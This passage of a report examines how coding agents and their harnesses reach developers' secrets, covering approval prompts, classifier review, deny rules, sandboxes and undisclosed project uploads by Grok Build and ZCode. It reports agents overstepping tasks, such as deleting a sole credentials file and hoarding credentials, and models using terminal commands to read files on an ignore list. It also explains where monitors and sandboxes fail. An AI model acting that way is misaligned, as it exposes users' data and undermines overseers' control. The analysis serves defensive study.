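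|---|---|---|---|
| All seven overreach actions | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Reading bank transactions | 22 of 34 people | 26 of 44 | 18 of 35 |
| Reading private messages | 22 of 34 people | 25 of 44 | 16 of 35 |

Advance rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

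The two reads of private data are the study's closest example of over-collection. The rules group did better relative to the others here because ten of its 35 members had chosen "never" for private information, which blocked both reads automatically. The 23 who chose "ask" approved the bank read 15 times and the message read 17 times. Neither read served the day's goals, so these participants would have lost nothing by choosing "never", but they could not have known that when they wrote their rules.

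Participants' earlier intentions were a weak guide to their later decisions. Before the simulation, they said how they would want an assistant to handle examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never" to an example, chosen "ask" for its category, and was later prompted to approve that same action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Participants took about nine seconds on average to answer a prompt. All three groups felt equally in control, although their results differed a good deal.

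The study used no real bank account or inbox, so participants may have been more relaxed about approving a read than they would be with their own messages. Other conditions favoured vigilance. The session lasted about eleven minutes, each prompt described the action in plain words, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had plenty of chances to notice something wrong. The categories were coarse, and "ask" is a reasonable answer to a category that mixes wanted and unwanted actions. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger in the original sample, so the additions probably did not cause it.

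Yan classed an action as overreach if the task did not require it, whether or not the participant welcomed it. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad of the call. This report's definition of over-collection depends more on what the user would recognise as having granted, and an approval given after a clear description is at least some evidence of that.

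### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts. This is the best-known figure on the subject, but Anthropic gives no sample, time period or breakdown for it. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

People often cite the 93% as proof that users click without looking, but it can't prove that. Suppose a share *p* of prompts is dangerous, and users approve a share *s* of the safe ones and *d* of the dangerous ones. The overall approval rate is then

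*a* = (1 − *p*)*s* + *pd*.

If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, users who catch every dangerous command and approve 94% of the rest have an approval rate of about 93%, the same as users who catch none and approve 93% of the rest. When danger is rare, *a* therefore provides almost no information about *d*, which is the number that matters for safety. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests in the snapshot above, and Trębacz and colleagues present that 99% as a sign that it works. The approval rate also excludes everything the harness does without asking, including ordinary project reads.

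Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual approval prompts. Users who reject a plan may only want a different design, but the gap shows that they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

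The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic used the result to justify a product change that it also credits with higher output. Still, the fall during a session is hard to explain by anything other than fatigue. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved every action, probably largely because they saw bad actions more often. Seven of their 18 actions were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad action in a whole session. Real coding work is much more like Anthropic's test in this respect.

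### When a model answers instead

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make users choose between answering repeated prompts and leaving the decisions to a model they cannot inspect. Anthropic now has a model make these decisions by default for many of its users. In Anthropic's experiment, the model caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. OpenAI still sends approval requests to the user by default and offers automated review as an option. The tests that Trębacz and colleagues report do not measure how many of the same dangerous actions people would have caught.

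Claude Code's classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking. Only the calls it flags go to a slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding. Together, the two checks blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted something the user had said as consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have tricked it into approving commands.

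Neither system reviews ordinary reads. OpenAI's reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, which excludes actions inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, reads in the project skip the classifier, and the harness omits them from the record the classifier uses to judge later actions. Anthropic lists reading `.env` and using a credential with the service it belongs to as allowed by default, and printing a live credential into the transcript as blocked. These rules seem inconsistent, because the contents of any file the agent reads become part of the transcript.

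One automated check examines file contents for prompt injection (text planted to hijack the agent), but it runs on Anthropic's servers, so the contents have already left the machine when the check runs. Each classifier check is also an additional model request, containing the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands.

Automated review is more useful against disclosure to third parties. By default, Claude Code's classifier should block any comment or message containing sensitive details the user hasn't cleared for that recipient, and any push of secrets to a public repository. In the billing example, this would probably stop the agent from repeating the database password on the issue tracker. Anthropic describes a case at its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing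 site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do. These controls guard against disclosure to outsiders, but they treat the model's own company as trusted.

### The case for asking

Prompts still deserve some credit. Without them, every overreach action in Yan's study would have run, and participants who answered a prompt for each action stopped three in five. About two thirds said no when shown a plain description of an action that would read their bank records or private messages. That is the best available sign that people would use a prompt about sensitive reads if they got one.

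Asking before every read may not help, because a coding agent can open dozens of files in a session, nearly all of them harmless, and Anthropic's testers had lost most of their vigilance after fifty prompts. Prompting only for files like `.env` would be more likely to work, though the harness would need some way to identify those files.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode, in which a classifier takes over approvals, is "arguably a regression" for someone who inspects every action closely, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A fair number of developers seem to want to oversee the agent themselves. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% refused blanket permissions and preferred to answer each time, and 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works.

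A prompt gives such users a chance to step in, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that they make better use of it when the question is larger and easier to read. Plans come too late to limit collection, though. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can't edit anything until the user approves, but it can read whatever it needs to write the plan. By the time a developer rejects the plan, Anthropic has already received the files the agent read.

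## Deny rules, ignore files and instructions not to read

Approval prompts rarely cover ordinary file reads, so a developer who wants to keep a file from the agent has to act before the agent reads it. The developer can give the model an instruction such as "don't open `.env`", add a deny rule or ignore file that the harness checks, or use an operating-system sandbox. None of these helps with a file the agent has already read. Claude Code applies a new deny rule from the model's next tool call, but the harness keeps resending the contents it has already read to the model.

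### Instructions, and the limits models infer

An instruction not to read a file influences which tool calls the model chooses, but only the model enforces it. Anthropic explains that sentences in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing instructions, shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. Soldani calls the belief that such a file constrains an agent "the most persistent category error in current practice". Even an obedient model can break the instruction by accident, because it can't always predict what the programs it runs will do. For example, it may run the billing tests when one of them prints the database settings after a failed connection. Instructions to the model also have no effect on background uploads like Grok Build's.

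Many users write no such instruction and trust the model to work out what is off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often agents get this wrong on harmless tasks. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two project files, two junk files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some live credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

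The researchers generated 500 scenarios from 101 starting examples. Each scenario contains traps, which are checks that detect particular actions outside the request. An action counts as overeager if the user did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place the researchers had listed as sensitive, such as the folder holding the user's login keys. Opening an irrelevant source file doesn't count, so the study misses much of what a user might call over-collection.

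To catch every action, the researchers logged the agent's shell commands and its use of built-in file tools, and compared the files before and after each run. They used fixed rules to determine whether a trap had fired. When people relabelled 50 runs, they confirmed 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged and found none that the rules had missed. The published rates may therefore be a little high, though all six disagreements came from one type of scenario.

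Qu and colleagues made about 7,500 runs with the permission checks switched off. They tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask whether it should continue. Three models ran in all four agents, with these shares of overeager runs:

| Agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
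| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, so how often a model oversteps depends heavily on the program it runs in. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks (74.8% against 69.9%), although the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out. With the vendors' own models, Codex overstepped in 13.8% of runs with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Gemini CLI in 16.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

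Thirty of the scenarios tempt the agent to hoard credentials it doesn't need. In a repeat of the experiment, Claude Code hoarded credentials in 26.7% of these runs, Codex in 16.7%, OpenHands in 10.0% and Gemini CLI in 9.3%. The ranking is uncertain because there are so few scenarios.

The study also tested whether stating the limits helps. For 76 scenarios, Claude Code received the same request with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. It overstepped in 0% to 3.9% of runs with the paragraph, depending on the model, and in 15.8% to 21.1% without it. The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, where the wording, files and traps also varied. An explicit statement of what was out of scope reduced the rate from 14.4% to 11.8% with GLM-4.6 and from 13.2% to 10.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and neither difference was statistically significant. Qu and colleagues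 treat the larger effect as an upper bound because they picked those 76 scenarios by hand. A developer who adds a line to CLAUDE.md can't know which result their own project will resemble.

Every scenario contains a temptation, so these rates overstate how often agents overstep in everyday work. They are also dated, since the study used Claude Code 2.1.117 and Soldani was describing 2.1.322 by November. Switching off the permission checks probably inflated the number of deletions too, but it would have changed little for reads inside the project, which Claude Code allows anyway. Unless the user has set up another safeguard, only the model's judgement therefore keeps it from opening `.env`.

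### What the harness and the operating system can see

The harness, not the model, enforces a deny rule. It compares each tool call with the rule before running the call, so the rule works even if the model fails to follow the user's instructions or keeps trying to open the file. But the harness checks only the tool's name and the text of the call. If the call starts a program, this check doesn't determine which files the program will open.

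A sandbox fills that gap. While a command runs, the operating system checks each attempt to open a file, including attempts by other programs the command starts, so the command's wording doesn't matter. The check applies only to processes inside the sandbox and depends on the file's location, so a command can still read a password if a copy is stored somewhere the sandbox allows.

According to Anthropic's documentation as of 25 November 2026, Claude Code's harness makes a "best-effort attempt" to apply a deny rule such as `Read(./.env)` to all built-in tools that read files, including searches. The rule also covers files that the user mentions in a prompt or has open in a connected editor, and shell commands that the harness recognises, such as `cat`. Anthropic says the rule doesn't stop a shell search of a whole folder that never names the file, or a script that opens the file itself.

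Some rules that look right don't protect the files they seem to cover. A deny rule written for the search tool, such as `Grep(docs/**)`, doesn't keep searches out of that folder. The harness ignores `.claudeignore` files, which some projects still have. A rule for `/secrets/**` in a user's personal settings protects a folder inside Claude Code's configuration directory, not the project's `secrets` folder.

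Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. When turned on, it covers shell commands and any processes they start, but not the built-in file tools. As of October 2026, Anthropic states that sandboxed commands can by default read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, and that no built-in list protects credentials, so the user has to name the files to block. A `Read` deny rule protects a file better because the harness also passes the rule to the sandbox, whereas the built-in `Read` tool can still open a file listed only in the sandbox settings.

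When a sandboxed command fails, the model may request to run it again outside the sandbox. The user decides in Manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. If a saved allow rule matches the command, the harness runs it without asking. A developer who once chose "don't ask again" for the test command has therefore also allowed the tests to run outside the sandbox. A setting turns these retries off.

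Companies can enforce such rules centrally. The University of Vermont (2026) tells its staff that users can't undo a deny rule set by the university but can widen what the sandbox may read.

Codex combines deny rules with its sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions*, as of July 2026, describes profiles that mark each path as readable, writable or denied, and its example denies `.env` files. A deny rule for a specific path still applies when the profile allows access to the surrounding folder. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes the profiles as a beta release whose rules the operating system enforces. Enforcement by the operating system suits Codex because it can read files with ordinary shell commands, as in Bolin's README example. In May 2026, even the strictest of OpenAI's older sandbox modes let Codex read files. *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (Vaughan, 2026)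 dates the option to deny reads to version 0.125, in April.

Cursor's ignore file, `.cursorignore`, lists files in the same way as `.gitignore`. Cursor's *Ignore files*, as of September 2026, says that the agent also skips everything in `.gitignore`, and that `.env` files and the `.git` folder are ignored by default. The page warns that terminal commands and connected tools may still be able to read ignored files, but this is too broad for commands run in Cursor's sandbox. Der_Simon (2026), in *Documentation feedback*, pointed out in June that sandboxed commands could not open his ignored files. A Cursor employee confirmed that the sandbox enforces the ignore list and proposed adding this to the documentation.

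GitHub Copilot, an assistant that works in several code editors and on the command line, calls its version content exclusion. Only administrators on the Business and Enterprise plans can set it, so a freelancer with a personal subscription cannot use it. On 24 August 2026, GitHub still stated that exclusion did not work in Agent mode in code editors, where Copilot acts as a coding agent. Exclusion also did not cover symbolic links (files that point to other files), and the editor could still pass on some details of an excluded file, such as variable types. On 2 September, GitHub extended exclusion to the desktop app and the command-line version (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026), but not to Agent mode in editors. For Agent mode users, GitHub (2026) had announced in March that Copilot in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, could run terminal commands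 in a sandbox.

| Product | What the harness checks | Exceptions the vendor states | What the operating system can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October–November 2026 | `Read` deny rules | Searches that don't name the file, and scripts that open it | Reads by shell commands, if the user turns the sandbox on |
| Codex, May–July 2026 | Permission profiles | Connected tools | Reads of any path the profile denies |
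| Cursor, June–September 2026 | `.cursorignore`, `.gitignore` and a default list | Connected tools, and commands outside the sandbox | Reads of ignored files by sandboxed commands |
| GitHub Copilot, March–September 2026 | Exclusions set by an administrator | Agent mode in editors, and symbolic links | Terminal commands in Visual Studio Code, if sandboxed |

### Excluded files that agents read anyway

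The earliest of these cases involve shell commands. Freitag found that Claude Code 1.0.85 would print a denied `.env` file, without prompting the user, through a shell command that the harness classified as harmless. When he tried again in version 2.0.22, the harness detected the denied file in the command and prompted the user first.

Cursor's users ran into the same problem. In *env Content is Being Captured With Command*, a user of a December 2025 version complained that the agent had accessed `.env` through the terminal, and Cursor's staff replied that ignore files could not block terminal commands. In another thread, *Security/Privacy issue*, a user described models that recognized a file was on the ignore list but still looked for its contents through the terminal. The staff called this a known limitation and suggested requiring confirmation for terminal commands, which means relying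 on approval prompts again. The models' behavior also shows why an ignore list is a poor way to tell a model what the user wants, because a model that treats a refusal as an obstacle will look for another route, as Codex seems to have done with the interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study.

Cursor's built-in search tool could also read ignored files in February 2026, according to *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*. By June, the employee who answered Der_Simon said that all the built-in file tools, including search, always check the ignore list.

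Cursor's sandbox stops terminal commands from reading ignored files, but only if the project is a Git repository, as staff confirmed in mid-2026 in *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*. In any other folder, commands can read those files, and the user gets no warning. The user who reported this accepted the technical reason but argued that the sandbox should refuse to start. That seems right, since a developer who has stopped worrying about a file is worse off with a control that fails silently than with no control.

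*Sandbox .cursorignore bypass*, from July 2026 or soon after, is the most relevant case for the billing example. A user showed that the sandbox hid an ignored file but left its committed versions readable in the Git history. Cursor's staff agreed that this was a coverage gap and said they had passed it on to the team. In the meantime, they advised adding the folders where Git stores old versions to the ignore list. They described the whole arrangement as "a strong guardrail rather than a hard boundary" and recommended keeping the most sensitive values out of commits.

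Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* makes the clearest complaint about Codex. It warns that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its configuration, contrary to OpenAI's documentation. Duke may have tested a version from before the April change that Vaughan describes, so the warning may no longer hold.

Copilot's command-line version didn't apply exclusions until September 2026. Early that year, a reply on Microsoft's community site advised developers to assume that an agent could read any file they can, and to keep sensitive data out of the project folder.

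Several of these fixes closed one route after a user had found it. Harness rules are prone to this because there are many ways to read a file, and somebody has to think of each one. A sandbox needs far fewer additions, but it still depends on somebody listing every place the secret is stored. Vendors mostly avoid promising more than this. In *Excluding files from AI*, Kellermann asked whether Cursor's "best effort" to leave out ignored files meant there was no guarantee, and a staff member confirmed that it did.

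### The secrets file and the old password

In the billing example, a line in CLAUDE.md telling the model not to open `.env` would probably work most of the time. It is most likely to fail when the tests can't reach the database, because the task then gives the model a reason to open the file.

A `Read` deny rule blocks the obvious ways of opening the file but still lets the test program load the password, which the tests need. The rule doesn't cover the tests' output, so it won't stop a failing test from printing the password.

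Turning on the sandbox as well would stop the test program from opening `.env`, so the tests would fail for a new reason. The agent might then try to run them outside the sandbox, and a saved rule for the test command would approve this without a prompt. On Linux, Claude Code can avoid this problem for some credentials by showing sandboxed commands a placeholder and having a program outside the sandbox insert the real value into web requests to approved servers. That could work for the payment key but won't help with the database password, because most database software can't connect through that program. A separate test database with invented customers and its own password is a better solution, since it hardly matters if the agent reads that password. The developer can then keep the live credentials out of the project folder, as the reply on Microsoft's site recommends.

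The old server password is harder to protect by any of these methods, because it remains only in an earlier version of `billing.py`. A rule against reading that file would prevent the repair. The developer could tell the model to stay out of the Git history, but three years after somebody deleted the password, they may well have forgotten that the history still contains it.

A rule against Git commands that show old versions would block the command in its usual form. Anthropic warns that such rules match the text of a command and are not a security boundary. Blocking the folders where Git keeps old versions, as Cursor's staff suggest, is more thorough. It should also stop sandboxed commands from using most of the history, including the record of why the late-fee calculation changed.

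Changing the password on the server avoids all of this. The agent can then read the history, but the old password it finds there no longer works.

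## Uploads made outside the permission system: Grok Build and ZCode

Approval prompts, deny rules and ignore files all work by intercepting tool calls, but a harness can send files without making one. The harness is a program running under the developer's account, so it can open any file the developer can, and it is already connected to the vendor's servers. To upload a project, it lists the folder, packs the files into an archive and sends it. The model doesn't initiate the upload, and no record of it enters the model's context.

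Uploads made outside the permission system don't trigger approval prompts, and deny rules don't apply to them. An instruction to leave a file alone goes only to the model, not to the code that uploads files. A vendor can choose to apply a user's exclusions to its own uploads, as Cursor did when its former index skipped everything listed in `.gitignore`, but the user can't force it to.

In 2026, independent researchers found two products uploading whole projects outside the permission system: Grok Build, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, in July, and ZCode, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in September.

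xAI's own documentation described the limit accurately. According to a copy that Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks changes to software and its documentation, made on 28 June, Grok Build's permission system controls which tool calls the model can execute. Grok Build also approves file reads, searches and commands such as `git log` automatically in every mode. It has an optional sandbox, which is off by default. Even the strictest of the standard sandbox profiles lets Grok read the current project, and it blocks network access only for the processes that Grok starts. A developer who had turned everything on would still have left the harness able to read the project and reach xAI.

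### Capturing Grok Build's traffic

The evidence on Grok Build comes from *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, by the independent researcher cereblab (2026). cereblab ran version 0.2.93 on a Mac, logged in with an ordinary consumer account, and routed its traffic through mitmproxy, a program that intercepts and decrypts traffic between an application and the internet. cereblab recorded each request's destination, size and contents, along with the server's reply. The test projects contained canaries, unique markers planted in files so that a marker in the traffic proves the file was sent.

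The first test covered files that Grok read. One was a secrets file with a fake API key (a credential for an online service) and a fake database password. Both appeared unredacted in a 48,070-byte model request to xAI. Any agent with a remote model would have sent the same contents to its model. But Grok's harness also automatically packed them into a separate archive, a record of the session, and sent it to an xAI storage address, where the server accepted it.

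cereblab then asked for something that required no files at all. The prompt was "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." The project was a real one, with a canary in a file that nothing in the prompt mentioned. Grok sent 152,102 bytes to the storage address, and the server accepted them. They turned out to be a Git bundle, a single file that holds a repository's committed files together with their history. cereblab ran `git clone` on the captured bundle, as one would to download any repository, and got back 47 files, four commits and the canary with its marker intact. On a second, unrelated project, Grok uploaded a bundle of 31,743 bytes, and cereblab recovered that project's unread canary as well.

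The instruction did affect the model. In a separate control run with nearly the same prompt, none of the model requests contained the marker from an unread file. A developer who had checked only the conversation, or only the list of files the agent had opened, would have concluded that Grok had obeyed, which was true of the model.

To see how the upload scaled, cereblab filled a project with about 12 GB of random data, which compression can't shrink, and watched both channels in one session.

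| | Requests or pieces | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|
| To the model | 5 requests | 196,705 (192 KB) |
| To storage | 82 uploads, 73 of them about 75 MB each | 5.48 billion (5.10 GiB) |

Storage received roughly 27,800 times as much data as the model. The true ratio is higher, because cereblab stopped the capture while Grok was still uploading, a little under halfway through the project. The session also reached the limit on free use of the model, and xAI's server began refusing model requests. It still accepted 76 uploads of the user's files at or after the first refusal.

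Other users reported signs of the same behavior on their own machines. On 13 July, a developer posting as wetlink commented under cereblab's analysis that Grok's local log contained 339 entries for queued project uploads. The entries covered four projects, with a snapshot before and after each turn, and in one session Grok had treated the user's entire home folder as the project. The log doesn't show how many uploads arrived. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, relays a report from another user who started Grok in a home folder and watched it upload SSH keys (which log a user in to other computers), a password manager's database, photos and videos.

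A company firewall would have been little help, because the uploads cereblab captured went to `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`, which also handles model requests. Blocking that address would have stopped the agent from working.

In the billing example, Grok's bundle would have carried the old server password to xAI even if the user had only asked what a late fee was. The developers never committed `.env`, but it could still have reached storage in the session archive if the agent had opened it to see why the tests failed.

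### Limits of the captures

cereblab lists what the captures don't establish, and the list is worth taking seriously because some of the coverage went further. They show that xAI received and stored the data. They don't show that xAI trained a model on it. The Hacker News adds that the analysis makes no claim that xAI staff read any of the code.

The 12 GB test didn't finish. cereblab also watched uploads from projects of 64 MB, 600 MB and 3 GB but kept no logs of them, so the claim about scale depends on the one large run. The secrets file in the tests had been committed, and cereblab didn't test whether a file listed in `.gitignore` could also reach storage. A Git bundle can't contain a file that was never committed. But Grok's program code also refers to compressed archives of the whole working folder, and the reports about home folders suggest that it didn't always upload only bundles.

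An early draft of cereblab's analysis wrongly concluded that the large uploads had failed and that Grok had deleted them locally. cereblab had measured the traffic of only one process, while a separate process did the uploading. It withdrew the claim once the full capture showed the data leaving the machine.

### The switches Grok users had

Most people would have tried the "Improve the model" setting in their Grok account's data controls. cereblab turned it off and repeated the experiment. Grok still uploaded the repository, and xAI's server still sent the program a settings message in which `trace_upload_enabled` was true. The setting governs only training, so turning it off does not stop files from leaving the machine.

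Some settings did stop uploads, but they were lines in a configuration file. After testing them, wetlink first concluded that some had no effect, then posted a correction after realising that leftover environment variables (values the operating system passes to a program when it starts) on the test machine were overriding the file. According to the correction, Grok gives priority to environment variables, then the user's configuration file, then xAI's server.

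| Control, July 2026 | What it governed | Effect on the upload of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model", off | Training | None |
| `telemetry = false` with `trace_upload = false` | The session archive, including files the agent had read | wetlink credits them only with stopping the session archive |
| `disable_codebase_upload = true` | The upload of the whole project | Stopped it, even with uploads forced on by environment variable |
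| `/privacy` command | Retention | None on what Grok sends |
| xAI's server-side flags | Both uploads | Stopped it from 13 July |

xAI had documented the session archive, and wetlink found both telemetry keys in the configuration guide that came with Grok. Nobody has shown that xAI had documented the upload of the whole project. wetlink doesn't say that `disable_codebase_upload` appears in that guide. xAI's enterprise page of 28 June mentions disabling telemetry as a policy that administrators might want to enforce, but it doesn't name a key for project uploads. The page also describes six phases of a session's data flow, from the user's prompt to the end of the session, and none of them is a repository upload. cereblab didn't find the upload mechanism in the installation script or the quick-start material either, but didn't search everything xAI had published.

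Another commenter, who had examined the program with Claude Code's help, concluded that the server's `trace_upload_enabled` setting governs both the trace and project uploads. If so, the documented `trace_upload` key might have stopped both, which would count in xAI's favour. wetlink tested the uploads as separate channels, and those tests are probably the better guide because they were run against the program itself.

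### xAI's account

On 15 July, xAI published Grok Build's source code with a statement. Willison quotes its central claim: "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." xAI acknowledged that the early beta had kept data by default for everyone except customers with zero data retention, and said it had switched that default off on 12 July.

xAI's claim that it respected users' choices is consistent with everything cereblab and wetlink measured. If a user had put the right line in the configuration file, Grok wouldn't have uploaded the project. But the claim holds only for people who knew there was an upload to disable. Gergely points out that xAI neither asked developers to opt in nor notified them. Someone who turned off "Improve the model" to keep their code private would have thought they had already made the choice that xAI says it respected.

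Musk wrote that keeping some data helps with debugging and that users' privacy settings are "always respected". Gergely replies that nobody needs Git history or secrets files for debugging. This slightly overstates the case, because an engineer needs the files as they stood at the time to reproduce a failed session, and two snapshots per turn would serve that purpose. But the engineer doesn't need every earlier version of every file, and there is nothing to debug in a session where the user asked for the word "OK".

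xAI also pointed users to `/privacy`, a command typed inside Grok. Its official account on X said that consumers could run it to disable retention and delete data already synced. Gergely describes it as a hidden command that nobody had told users about, and cereblab as something xAI added after the analysis came out. Either way, cereblab tested it on the wire and found that it governs how long xAI keeps data and doesn't reduce what Grok sends. xAI's documentation agrees. It added a passage on the command to its security page on 28 July, as Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) records. In October the page, SpaceXSI's *Security* (the company now uses that name in its documentation), said that the setting disables "code data retention" and that Grok also shows a screen asking for permission to keep data for improving the product and the model. A record of changes to the source code, Tech Dev Notes'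 *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026), is more explicit that `/privacy` leaves the telemetry and `trace_upload` settings alone.

The uploads stopped on 13 July without any action by users. In six new tests, cereblab's installed copy, still version 0.2.93, made no storage uploads. xAI's server was now sending it `disable_codebase_upload: true` and `trace_upload_enabled: false`, and another developer, Peter Dedene, reported the same flag on his account. A server-side flag can protect everyone at once, including people who never update, but it leaves the decision with xAI. The Hacker News cites an analysis that found the upload code still present in the later version 0.2.99, so at that point xAI could have resumed uploads without an update. The source code released on 15 July went further, at least for the session archive, because the function that used to upload it now returns a fixed error.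 Developers who don't want to depend on either measure can keep the line in the configuration file, which, according to wetlink, overrides the server.

Musk promised that xAI would delete everything uploaded up to that point. Deletion doesn't undo the disclosure, so anyone who had used Grok on a project with a password in its history still had to change that password. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* lists what remained unclear after the announcement, including how many people were affected, which versions uploaded the data, how long xAI had stored it and whether anyone had looked at it.

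### A 313 MB file that wouldn't go

ZCode is a desktop coding agent that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in July 2026, the month of the Grok Build affair. According to 林 and 郑 in *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Z.ai promoted it as an alternative for developers uneasy about Anthropic's remote control over Claude Code.

In September, a Chinese developer clearing disk space noticed that ZCode's folder had grown past 700 MB. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) describes its contents. The largest item was a 313 MB encrypted archive, and a small status file beside it listed the name of a commercial project and 564 failed upload attempts. ZCode had skipped the folders of third-party code that made up most of the 10 GB project, packed the remaining 345 MB, and was waiting to retry the upload.

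ferstar then took the program apart to find out where the archive was going. The client first asks Z.ai's server for permission to upload, and receives a public key, a size limit and temporary credentials for a storage service run by Alibaba Cloud. It compresses the files and encrypts them with a random key made for the occasion, then encrypts that random key with the public key. Finally it sends the archive straight to Alibaba Cloud, which notifies Z.ai that it has arrived.

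Anyone can lock data with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it, and the private key never leaves Z.ai. Neither the developer nor ZCode could therefore open a file on the developer's own disk that contained the developer's own code. ferstar argues that a key only the server can use has one purpose, which is to let the server read the code. This is somewhat overstated, because the encryption also keeps Alibaba Cloud and anyone listening on the network from reading the archive, and a service that writes documentation in the cloud would have to decrypt what it receives. However, the arrangement fits badly with one purpose Z.ai later gave, restoring earlier versions of a user's work, because the user's machine can't restore anything from a file it can't open.

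ZCode did keep a readable list of the archive's contents, and ferstar worked through it. Of 42,411 files, measured by size:

| Part of the archive | Share |
|---|---|
| Git's cache of large files, such as images and other binaries | 56.8% |
| Git's stored versions of the project's files | 29.6% |
| Git's log of local actions | 0.2% |
| Source code and documents | 13.4% |

Git data made up 86.6% of the archive, and about an eighth was the code as it stood that day. 林 and 郑 explain that ZCode had rules to exclude files over 1 MB and files that usually hold secrets, such as those ending in `.pem` or `.key`. But it checked its rules in sequence, and a rule that admitted the whole Git folder came before both of them. Files in that folder were never checked against the other two rules, so almost 200 MB of large files got past the 1 MB limit. Claude Code's permission rules avoid this kind of mistake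 by checking deny rules first.

A filter for secret files wouldn't have caught the old password in the billing example anyway, because the password is in an earlier version of `billing.py`, a filename that doesn't suggest the file contains secrets.

ZCode took a snapshot before it sent each of the user's prompts to the model and another when a task finished, and ferstar counted up to 62 in one active session. After ferstar deleted the waiting archive, ZCode built a new one within half an hour. ZCode also packed its own global settings with each snapshot. *ZCode lädt Git-Historie heimlich hoch* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists among these settings the instruction files that users write for their agent, which apply to all of their projects.

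### Whether anything arrived

The 564 failures mean that ferstar's large archive probably never reached Z.ai. But Stan (2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* that a smaller file had already left ferstar's machine.

Two other people checked their own machines. According to Cornelißen, a developer called Zuixi found that ZCode writes a particular entry in its status file only after the storage service has confirmed receipt. Both of Zuixi's test machines had the entry. A blogger, Feng Ruohang, repeated ferstar's steps on a Mac with four ZCode projects, and 林 and 郑 report that at least one of the projects had the same entry.

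This evidence is weaker than cereblab's in one respect, because nobody outside Z.ai has opened a ZCode archive, while cereblab recovered a canary from the captured traffic. The ZCode evidence consists of the list of contents, the program's code and the confirmation marks, which agree with one another. Z.ai hasn't disputed that uploads took place.

### Two switches that governed something else

After reading the code behind two ZCode settings that looked relevant, ferstar concluded that neither affected the packing or the upload. "Optimize Experience" controlled whether Z.ai could train on the user's data, and "Repo Snapshot Indexing" controlled whether Z.ai's server built a search index from a snapshot after receiving it. Zuixi turned off "Repo Snapshot Indexing" on one machine, and the storage service still accepted the snapshot.

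The name of the second switch makes this worse than the Grok case. "Improve the model" at least describes what it controls, but a developer who turns off "Repo Snapshot Indexing" could hardly guess that this stops only the indexing and that ZCode still takes and uploads snapshots of the repository.

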